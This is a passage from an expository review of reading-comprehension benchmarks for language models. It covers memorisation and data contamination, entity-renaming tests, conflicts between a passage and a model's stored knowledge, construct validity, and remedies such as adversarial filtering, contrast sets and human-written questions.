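These results matter for the Children's Book Test because its old books, like the pre-1923 novels, come from Project Gutenberg. A recent model that does well on the test may have memorised some of the stories. Memorisation can also cause mistakes. When GPT-4 and ChatGPT guessed wrongly, they were more likely to name a character from a book they had memorised than from one they had not.

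A correct name doesn't prove that a model has memorised the sentence. For example, GPT-4 correctly filled in "Okonkwo" before "and his family went to the farm with baskets of seed-yams". A model that has learned the plot of *Things Fall Apart* might infer the main character's name from the yams alone. The researcher who scored 0% used only the information in the passage, so that score doesn't rule this out.

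Common names can also raise false alarms. *ANIMASK* (2026) ran this test and four others on stories meant to be new to its models. The researchers checked every warning by hand and found no memorised text. Some warnings came from names that any model could guess, and others from repeated scene headings or technical faults.

A better control is to run the same test on text that the model can't have seen. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with scientific papers and finds a small difference between seen and unseen text for older models and a larger one for newer models. *OWL* (2025) compares translations and finds that accuracy is high for famous books but close to zero for less prominent works and for translations the models had not seen.

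A low score is weak evidence that a text is new to a model, because the model may remember other parts of it. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint* (2025) therefore also deletes words that are hard to guess, such as "loam" in a sentence about soft ground. This identifies memorised books more precisely than asking the model to continue a passage.

### When overlap with training data raises a score

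Developers who have the training data can search it for test questions. They usually count a question as contaminated if it shares a sequence of several words with the training text. *GLaM* (2021) found such overlap in 9,861 of 10,000 ReCoRD questions and 1,125 of 5,153 LAMBADA passages.

The usual next step is to compare a model's score on the clean questions with its overall score. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that a "significant minority" of LAMBADA seemed to be in GPT-3's training data, with a negligible effect on the score. The comparison hardly works for ReCoRD with GLaM's data, because only 139 clean questions remain. If a model gets about 90% of them right, the margin of error is five percentage points either way, so a moderate benefit from memorized text could go undetected.

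Overlap can also be harmless. A model that has seen the passage but not the question or answer gains little, because the test supplies the passage anyway. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) found heavy overlap between the training data and SQuAD but no gain in score. For HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending, it found both heavy overlap and a large gain.

In ReCoRD, the question sentence matters most because its original version contains the answer. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) found that 68% of the 10,000 validation questions overlapped with its training data in some way. A separate check of the question sentences in a sample of 10,000 training examples found that 23% overlapped. According to the paper, matching word sequences produces false alarms, and the questions without overlap may differ from the others in difficulty.

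### Changing the names in a passage

Another approach is to rename people and places in the test without changing the training data. If a model relies on the passage, new names should make little difference. But accuracy can drop even if the model wasn't relying on recalled text, because the new names may be unusual or the replacement may have made the passage inconsistent, for example by changing a name but not the nationality that goes with it.

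In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) separated some of these causes using earlier models. They replaced the answer's name throughout the question and passage with one of three kinds of substitute. The table shows how often BERT's answer exactly matched the correct one after training on each dataset.

| Names used | SQuAD (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
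|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 73.4 |
| Names from other answers in the same test | 78.7 | 59.0 |
| Other real names | 78.8 | 50.4 |
| Random letters | 76.9 | 25.4 |

Replacing names with others from the same test lowered BERT's score on TriviaQA by 14 points. Unusual spelling can't explain this drop, because the replacements are no more unusual than the originals. BERT had probably learned to connect particular names with particular questions, such as a novelist's name with any question about an author. Using other real names lowered the score by another nine points and random letters by another 25, which shows how much an unfamiliar name can lower the score by itself.

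Yan and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA encourages such habits because its makers matched questions with web pages that contain the answer, without making sure the pages support it. On SQuAD, the drop is so small that faulty replacements might explain it. In a hand check of TriviaQA examples, 3% to 13% of the replacements were wrong, depending on the type of name.

Jiang and Ferraro (2024) tested more recent models in *Beyond Math* by replacing characters' names in six tasks based on television series, films and novels. GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying the speaker in a television script fell from 78.2% to 32.0%. On questions about conversations in the series *Friends*, it fell only from 44.3% to 38.6%. Three people answered sample questions with both sets of names, and their accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points, so the new names had not made the questions unanswerable.

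Jiang and Ferraro attribute the drop mainly to the loss of memorised wording, but the new names also make it harder to use ordinary knowledge about the characters. Someone who knows that Sheldon is pedantic can recognise a pedantic line as his without remembering the script, but not when he has been renamed "Jie Zhang".

### A controlled test with fictitious names

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took more care to keep passages consistent in *MemoReason*. They started with 100 texts, most of them introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics, and wrote 12 questions about each. Some answers are stated in the text, while others require arithmetic, working with dates or another kind of inference. They made ten versions of each text with invented names, numbers and dates, using rules to preserve the logic. For example, if 14 casualties consist of nine injured and five dead, the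 new numbers must add up too.

The table shows overall accuracy for five of the nine models. The last column is the error rate on the fictitious texts divided by the error rate on the real ones.

| Model | Real (%) | Fictitious (%) | Drop in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 3.4 | 1.78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 3.4 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 3.0 | 1.36 |
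| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 5.3 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 1.4 | 1.06 |

All nine models lost 6.5 to 8.1 points on reasoning questions whose answers change with the names and numbers. But when they got such a question wrong, they gave the answer from the real article only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiar content evidently helps these models, but seldom because they skip the passage and repeat a remembered answer.

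Tighidet and colleagues do not establish how familiarity helps. Knowing what kind of thing a name refers to may make a text easier for both people and models to follow. The invented names may also be harder to process, as random letters were for BERT. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers 92.3% of the questions about fictitious texts, which it could hardly do from memory.

### Passages that contradict what a model knows

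Replacing only some of the names in a passage can make it contradict what the model learned in pretraining, as when a text about the moon landing keeps "NASA" but changes the astronauts. Tighidet and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they replaced more of the names and numbers, until about half had been replaced, and then partly recovered as the texts became completely fictitious. A half-changed passage therefore tests how a model handles such contradictions as well as its reading comprehension.

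Experiments in which a passage contradicts a model's remembered answer give very different results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models still gave the remembered answer 47% of the time after a name in the passage was swapped. When Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluently written false passages, models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which compares several such experiments, attributes the difference to the quality of the passages. A passage with one swapped name may look like a mistake.

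A model may also follow the passage because it doesn't recall the fact that the passage contradicts, which could be mistaken for careful reading. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) therefore first asks each model for the facts without any conflicting text, and finds that small models recall almost none of them in some categories, such as the founders of companies.

Following the text is right in a reading test but can be wrong elsewhere. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge. Plausible false passages reduced its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. By contrast, *MRCEval* (2025), a reading benchmark, found that all the models it tested were weak on passages that contradict known facts, and attributes this to relying too much on memory. Models can therefore rely too much on either the passage or memory,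 depending on the task and on how convincing the passage is.

### Answering without the passage

The simplest test of prior knowledge is to withhold the passage. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of TriviaQA questions without the documents the dataset supplies. Renaming also hurt BERT badly on this dataset. As with the partial-input baselines, answering correctly without a passage doesn't show that a model ignores the passage when it has one.

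*Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives results for four OLMo models with 7 to 13 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Correct without the passage (%) | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2.4 to 5.8 | Short phrase |
| HotpotQA | 2.8 to 9.3 | Mostly a short phrase |
| BoolQ | 36.4 to 61.4 | Yes or no |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 52.1 to 56.5 | Short phrase or "unanswerable" |

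The two high results are weak evidence of memory. Random guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right. In SQuAD 2.0, many questions have no answer, and the prompt told the models to write "unanswerable" for those. A model without a passage could write it every time and be right on many questions. The low SQuAD 1.1 scores may understate what the models could guess, because the same prompt allowed them to decline there too.

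*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) avoids this problem by telling six leading models to guess even when unsure. It estimates that random guessing would get about 3% of its questions about document collections right, and that nearly all of these correct guesses would be on questions with two possible answers. Any score above 3% reflects memory or informed guessing.

*MGAL* (2026) tests models on long documents in several languages. Average accuracy was 73% with the document and 31% without it. Without the document, the models could still name 2030 as the target year for reducing malaria, which is widely known. But when asked how many obstacles a document lists, one model answered "many" instead of "two". Much of the 31% therefore seems to come from public facts, and most of the remaining correct answers needed the text.

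Private documents most clearly separate reading from recall. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) asked models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients, which developers are very unlikely to have had. The best models were right about 95% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a rule that looked for matching strings of text. Models evidently don't need to have memorised a text to answer questions about it, though string matching was enough to answer almost half of these questions.

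### Do stronger models depend less on surface cues?

Stronger models clearly do better when some cues are missing. The models could not have recalled the patient records from training, and the best ones answered about 50 percentage points more of the questions correctly than the matching rule did. In *MRCEval*, larger models are better at questions that require reasoning over a text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Siro and Ajayi, 2023), larger versions of three older models were more robust than smaller ones when African names replaced the original names in SQuAD.

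Memory, however, has become a stronger cue. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 restored far more deleted names from famous books than ChatGPT did, and that BERT restored almost none. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3 and its successors had memorised about ten times as much of some books as the researchers' worst-case estimate.

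Language models also still rely on word matching. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes NoLiMa, a benchmark that exposes this dependence by removing the words that a question shares with the relevant part of a long text. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did best on the datasets where the two sentences it had to compare shared the most words. That is only a correlation, and sentences with similar wording may be easier to compare for other reasons.

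*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) points out that a language model can access every earlier word in its input, so it can easily predict a repeated name that human readers would have forgotten. This matters little in a 75-word LAMBADA passage but could help with a CNN article ten times as long.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest error ratio in *MemoReason*, but this does not by itself show that the strongest models depend most on familiar names. The same number of extra errors raises the ratio more for a model that makes few mistakes. If invented names caused three extra errors per 100 questions in every model, a model with four errors would go to seven, a ratio of 1.75, while one with 22 would go to 25, a ratio of 1.14. The drops in percentage points range from 1.3 to 5.3 across the nine models and show no steady trend with accuracy.

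## What separates comprehension from surface matching, and how to test for it

Whether a high cloze score is evidence of comprehension depends partly on what counts as comprehension, and researchers disagree about that.

One example of paraphrase, from the hand check by Chen and colleagues, is the question "X says he understands why entity0 won't play at his tournament". In the article, entity3 says that entity0 called to say "he wouldn't be playing here", so the answer is entity3.

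The other question is invented. An article follows a senator, ent5, through a lost vote, a lawsuit and an illness. It names ent5 nine times and nobody else more than twice. The question is "It has been a hard year for X". Matching words doesn't help, because no sentence in the article has similar wording, but counting names gives the right answer.

### What counts as comprehension

Hermann and colleagues took the least demanding view, that a test measures comprehension if nobody can answer it without the passage. Both examples meet this standard, even though a program can answer the senator question just by counting markers.

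A stricter view asks a test-taker to combine sentences, work out who "he" is and build a coherent picture of events. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, base their version on a psychological model of human reading with three levels:

- **Surface structure:** the words and grammar of each sentence.
- **Textbase:** the statements in the text and the local links between them, such as what a pronoun refers to.
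- **Situation model:** a connected picture of the whole text, covering time, place, causes and intentions, which also draws on background knowledge.

In one example, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps, and later goes into a forest. "Who climbed out of the castle?" can be answered from one sentence. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" requires linking "she" to the princess and recognizing that her climb was an escape. "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" requires a situation model, because the reader has to imagine events going differently.

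By this standard, the tournament question tests little, since a reader needs only one sentence and its references to answer it. The senator question requires more, because a reader must combine three separate setbacks to justify the answer, but it is also the one a program can answer by counting. A program that correctly answers questions calling for a situation model therefore hasn't necessarily built one. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa see the same problem in their question about the forest, which a program might answer by looking for any place mentioned in the passage.

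A third view is that recognising a paraphrase is itself part of reading. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, call the structure of single sentences an important aspect of meaning, although they want tests to go further. Frequency can be informative too. Zeldes and Lin found that summaries tend to include the people and things a text mentions most, so naming the most frequent person is a sensible guess about who matters. (Their study doesn't show that people use this cue when they answer cloze questions.)

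If this is right, whether a cue is a fault depends on what the test is meant to measure. The senator question fairly tests whether a program can find an article's main character, but it is a poor test of whether the program knows what happened to him. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa similarly call a pattern a bias if it holds only within one dataset, common sense if it holds in everyday experience, and factual knowledge if it holds without exception in the real world. Test makers have to decide which of these they want to measure.

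The share of questions that superficial clues can solve depends on whether recognising a paraphrase counts as reading. Gardner, Berant and colleagues cite the hand check as showing that these clues solve 97% of the answerable CNN questions, or 73 of 75. But 41 of those 73 are paraphrases. If those count as reading, superficial clues solve only 32 of the 75, or 43%.

Judging cues by purpose seems the most workable of the three views, provided that researchers state the purpose before they see the scores. Otherwise they could excuse any cue afterwards by saying that people use it too. Hermann and colleagues stated that their purpose was to measure reading comprehension, and few people would accept counting names as comprehension.

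### Construct validity

Psychologists call the underlying issue construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. For example, a low score on an arithmetic test in tiny print may reflect poor eyesight. Cloze tests have the opposite problem, since a high score may come from something other than reading.

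Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa take six aspects of construct validity from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. The last column of the table below applies them to the CNN questions, using results from other studies.

| Aspect | What it asks of a reading test | CNN questions |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the skills involved in reading? | 54 of 100 need only one matching or paraphrased sentence |
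| Substantive | Do test-takers reach the answers by the intended process? | A word-distance rule gets half of them right |
| Structural | Does the scoring reflect the different skills? | There is one accuracy figure for everything |
| Generalisability | Are the scores reliable, and do they hold elsewhere? | 25 of 100 questions are faulty, ambiguous or very hard |
| External | Do the scores fit those on other tests? | Networks also do well on Daily Mail, but the same cues work there |
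| Consequential | What happens when people rely on the scores? | Networks of that period followed misleading sentences in SQuAD |

Some researchers consider the substantive aspect of validity the most important and ask for "shortcut-proof" questions, which a model cannot answer with rules that work only on data like its training data. One way to check a question is to remove a feature and see whether people can still answer. If they can answer with dummy nouns in place of the pronouns, the question doesn't require working out what the pronouns refer to. This is a useful check on claims about skills, but it shows only what people need, and a model might still use a cue that no person would notice.

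Another suggestion is to ask about the steps as well as the answer. Before saying where the princess wandered after escaping, a program should be able to say who escaped and from where. A program that only looks for a place name would probably fail these extra questions.

No test can rule out every shortcut. Feng and colleagues point out that each test checks a guess about which shortcuts a model might use, and nobody can list them all. They argue that anyone who could write down every necessary test would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

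### The case for testing comprehension with questions

Gardner, Berant and colleagues postulate that a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. They consider this sufficient but not necessary, since there are other ways to show understanding. They prefer questions to a formal notation because no existing notation captures the full meaning of a paragraph. They exclude questions that depend on unrelated facts, such as the population of a country that the passage only names.

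The postulate is about arbitrary questions, but a benchmark contains only a limited sample of them. A good score is evidence of comprehension only if the model's method would also work on other questions. Someone who counts names can do fairly well on CNN but could not say why the senator lost the vote. Gardner, Berant and colleagues see such surface cues as the main pitfall of their approach, because a question that seems to require deep understanding can still be answerable from those cues.

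They review ten remedies. The table lists eight, with weaknesses that they or other researchers have found. The other two, writing questions against a model and making minimal pairs, come up below.

| Remedy | How it should help | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base questions and passages on different texts | They share less wording | Annotators found 27 of 100 Who-did-What questions unanswerable |
| Allow "no answer" | A model can't assume the answer is in the passage | Words such as "n't" can reveal which questions have no answer |
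| Ask questions in a dialogue | "How many?" makes sense only with the earlier questions | Sometimes only one answer is plausible anyway |
| Require several steps of reasoning | One matching sentence isn't enough | Researchers found shortcuts in these datasets too |
| Choose passages with several possible answers | "What year?" no longer has only one candidate | Word matching may still work |
| Require free-form answers | There is no short list to choose from | Automatic scoring is unreliable |
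| Test on several datasets | A cue from one may fail on another | Datasets often share cues |
| Ask for an explanation | The model has to show its evidence | It may not reflect how the model found the answer |

Gardner, Berant and colleagues consider free-form answers the most promising remedy. They say that shortcuts almost always arise from a limited set of possible answers, and that good automatic scoring of free-form answers would make many of the other remedies unnecessary. Free-form answers may not remove every shortcut, since LAMBADA's repeated words give a cue even without a candidate list.

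### Reporting partial-input scores

A partial-input baseline takes little extra work, since researchers only have to train one more model for each part of the input they remove. It would detect the counting cue in the senator question if that cue works across the dataset, but it would not detect the word matching in the tournament question.

A high score still doesn't establish what a full-input model does. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, the full-input model could often override the cue, but not equally well for every kind of label change. On the half of the 600 edited examples that came from ordinary natural language inference, it got 76% to 90% right for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% when "neither" became "supports". The paper's summary, that accuracy was consistently above 70%, leaves out this exception.

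### Removing questions that simple models solve

Filtering like that used for Who-did-What targets a known cue. A filter based on counting would remove many questions like the one about the senator. Filtering can also make a test much harder. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored 80% to 90% on the MNLI inference dataset before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with their strongest model. Guessing would get about a third right.

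Harder questions also make it easier to compare good models. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* estimates that a few thousand questions can distinguish 80% accuracy from 81%, but that distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

The main objection to a filtered test is that it may reward models for being different from the filter model instead of better. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a filter keeps only the 20 that A gets wrong. Model B is equally good but makes unrelated mistakes, so it should get about 16 of the 20 right, or 80%. Model C is better than both, with 90 of the 100 correct, but A also makes all ten of its mistakes. C scores 50% on the filtered test and ranks below B. Bowman and Dahl warn that researchers could exploit this by training models to avoid the filter model's particular mistakes.

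How well a filter works also depends on the strength of the model it uses. The wrong answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, were chosen to be hard for a group of simple and partial-input classifiers. Feng and colleagues note that BERT, a stronger model that received the full input, then solved the test easily.

Bowman and Dahl would keep ordinary benchmarks for regular use and hold occasional competitions in which people try to write questions that each system will get wrong. This would avoid removing skills from the main test just because one model already has them.

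### Paired questions with minimal changes

A minimal pair is two nearly identical examples with different answers. A model that relies on a cue in the text they share will give the same answer to both and get at least one wrong.

In an invented example, the question is "X sold the boat to ent4", and the original passage reads, "ent1 said ent3 had sold the old boat to ent4." An edited version reads, "ent1 admitted to ent3 having sold the old boat to ent4." The seller is now ent1, but the word-distance rule still picks ent3, whose total distance is 8 in both versions.

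In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made such edits for ten datasets. They call the edited versions of an example a contrast set, and a model is consistent on a set if it gets the original and every edited version right. The table shows results for four reading datasets, with F1 scores for the first two and percentages of correct answers for the other two.

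| Dataset | Original test | Edited examples | Consistent sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

Some of the drop in the model's scores could come from harder or less clear examples. On Quoref, which tests coreference, people's scores also fell, from 95.2 to 88.4, which is almost half the model's drop. On ROPES, people lost only 3 points while the model lost 15.

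The ROPES figures also allow a rough check on how the two answers in a pair are related. If they were independent, the model would get both right in 47.7% × 32.5%, or about 16%, of pairs. The actual figure is 17.6%. Getting the original right therefore says very little about whether the model can handle the edited version, which is hard to reconcile with a secure understanding of the passage. (This assumes that the original questions in these pairs are about as difficult as the rest of the test.)

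Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples need about 17 to 50 hours of expert work. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues recommend that a dataset's authors make the edits themselves before release, without checking each one against a model. Failures on the edited examples reveal a problem, but the main limit of the test is that a model can pass without understanding the text, since nobody can write every possible variation.

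Pairs can also keep the information the same and change the wording. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) wrote 201 questions about two stories and grouped those that ask for the same fact. XLNet, a pretrained language model, answered 37% of the questions correctly, but got every question right in only 20% of the groups. People's scores fell only from 96% to 93%. The test covered just two stories and one model, but XLNet's drop was much larger than people's.

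### Questions written by people

Human writers, unlike software, can judge what a question requires. But Dunietz and colleagues point out that writers left to themselves tend to write simple questions that share words with the passage. Writers also rarely ask about things that seem obvious to them but that a machine may not know.

Dunietz and colleagues recommend first deciding what a reader should know after reading. For stories, they propose asking where things are, what happens when, what causes events and why characters act. For example, if a dog runs inside when it rains, the question writer should ask why it did so instead of staying put. They object that CNN/Daily Mail questions cover whatever names software can delete instead of systematically chosen content, a problem that harder questions would not fix.

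Another approach is to show question writers whether a model can answer their question and reward them when it fails. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022) compares this with ordinary question writing, using 4,340 multiple-choice questions written by online workers who had passed a test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions whose answers the checkers agreed on.

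| | Ordinary writing | Writing against a model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0 | 92.0 |
| The model that writers tried to fool | 75.9 | 29.0 |
| Average of eight other models | 85.2 | 70.5 |

The questions became harder for models in general, while people did almost as well as before. But the targeted model lost 47 points and the others about 15, so much of the added difficulty was specific to that model. Writers also learned which tricks worked and asked more questions about numbers and more generic questions, such as "which of the following is correct?"

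Models did much worse when the researchers removed the passage or the question, so these human-written questions had no severe partial-input cues. Workers received $2 for each question, and five checkers shared another $2, so each question cost about $4 before bonuses and fees. At that rate, a set as large as CNN's 380,298 training questions would cost about $1.5 million. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) adds that writing examples to fool a model is probably more expensive than ordinary writing because somebody has to verify that the examples are correct.

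### Varied passages

Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues also tested whether difficult texts lead to difficult questions. Their passages came from seven sources, including children's stories, magazine articles and law school admission exams. They measured difficulty as people's accuracy minus the models' average accuracy.

Passage length had almost no correlation with difficulty (0.01), and reading level had only a slight negative one (−0.08). The gap between people and models was largest on the children's stories (21 points) and smallest on the magazine articles (11 points). Technical texts led to more questions about logic, and stories led to more about time and place.

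Varied passages can therefore widen the range of skills a test covers, at little extra cost, but they don't remove shortcuts. The finding that passages hardly affect difficulty may not apply to automatic cloze tests. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues told their writers to make questions challenging, and a skilled writer can do that even with a simple story. Software that generates cloze questions can only use what is already in the text, and counting names works much better relative to chance on CNN than on the Children's Book Test.

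### Recent guidance on benchmark design

Many of these problems persist in newer benchmarks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

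Their eight recommendations begin with defining the skill and what doesn't count as having it. For a cloze test, the definition could say that picking the most frequent name is not comprehension. They also advise measuring unrelated skills separately, sampling questions representatively and checking whether a model's errors come from lacking the skill or from something else. The other recommendations cover reused data, test questions leaking into training data, statistics and a written case for the test's validity. They don't expect every benchmark to follow every recommendation, but they ask its authors to explain any omissions.

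*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) looks for underlying abilities in the scores of many models on many tests. Standard statistical methods tend to find a factor that mostly reflects model size. Kearns's alternative lets size influence a model's abilities, which then influence its scores, and allows for measurement error. It predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than an existing method based on model size and performance.

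Kearns argues that combining many imperfect tests should give a better estimate of an ability than any one of them. This works for errors that differ from test to test. But if word matching raises scores on every reading test, averaging will not remove its effect, and researchers could mistake skill at matching words for reading comprehension. The collection therefore still needs some tests on which this shortcut fails, such as minimal pairs.
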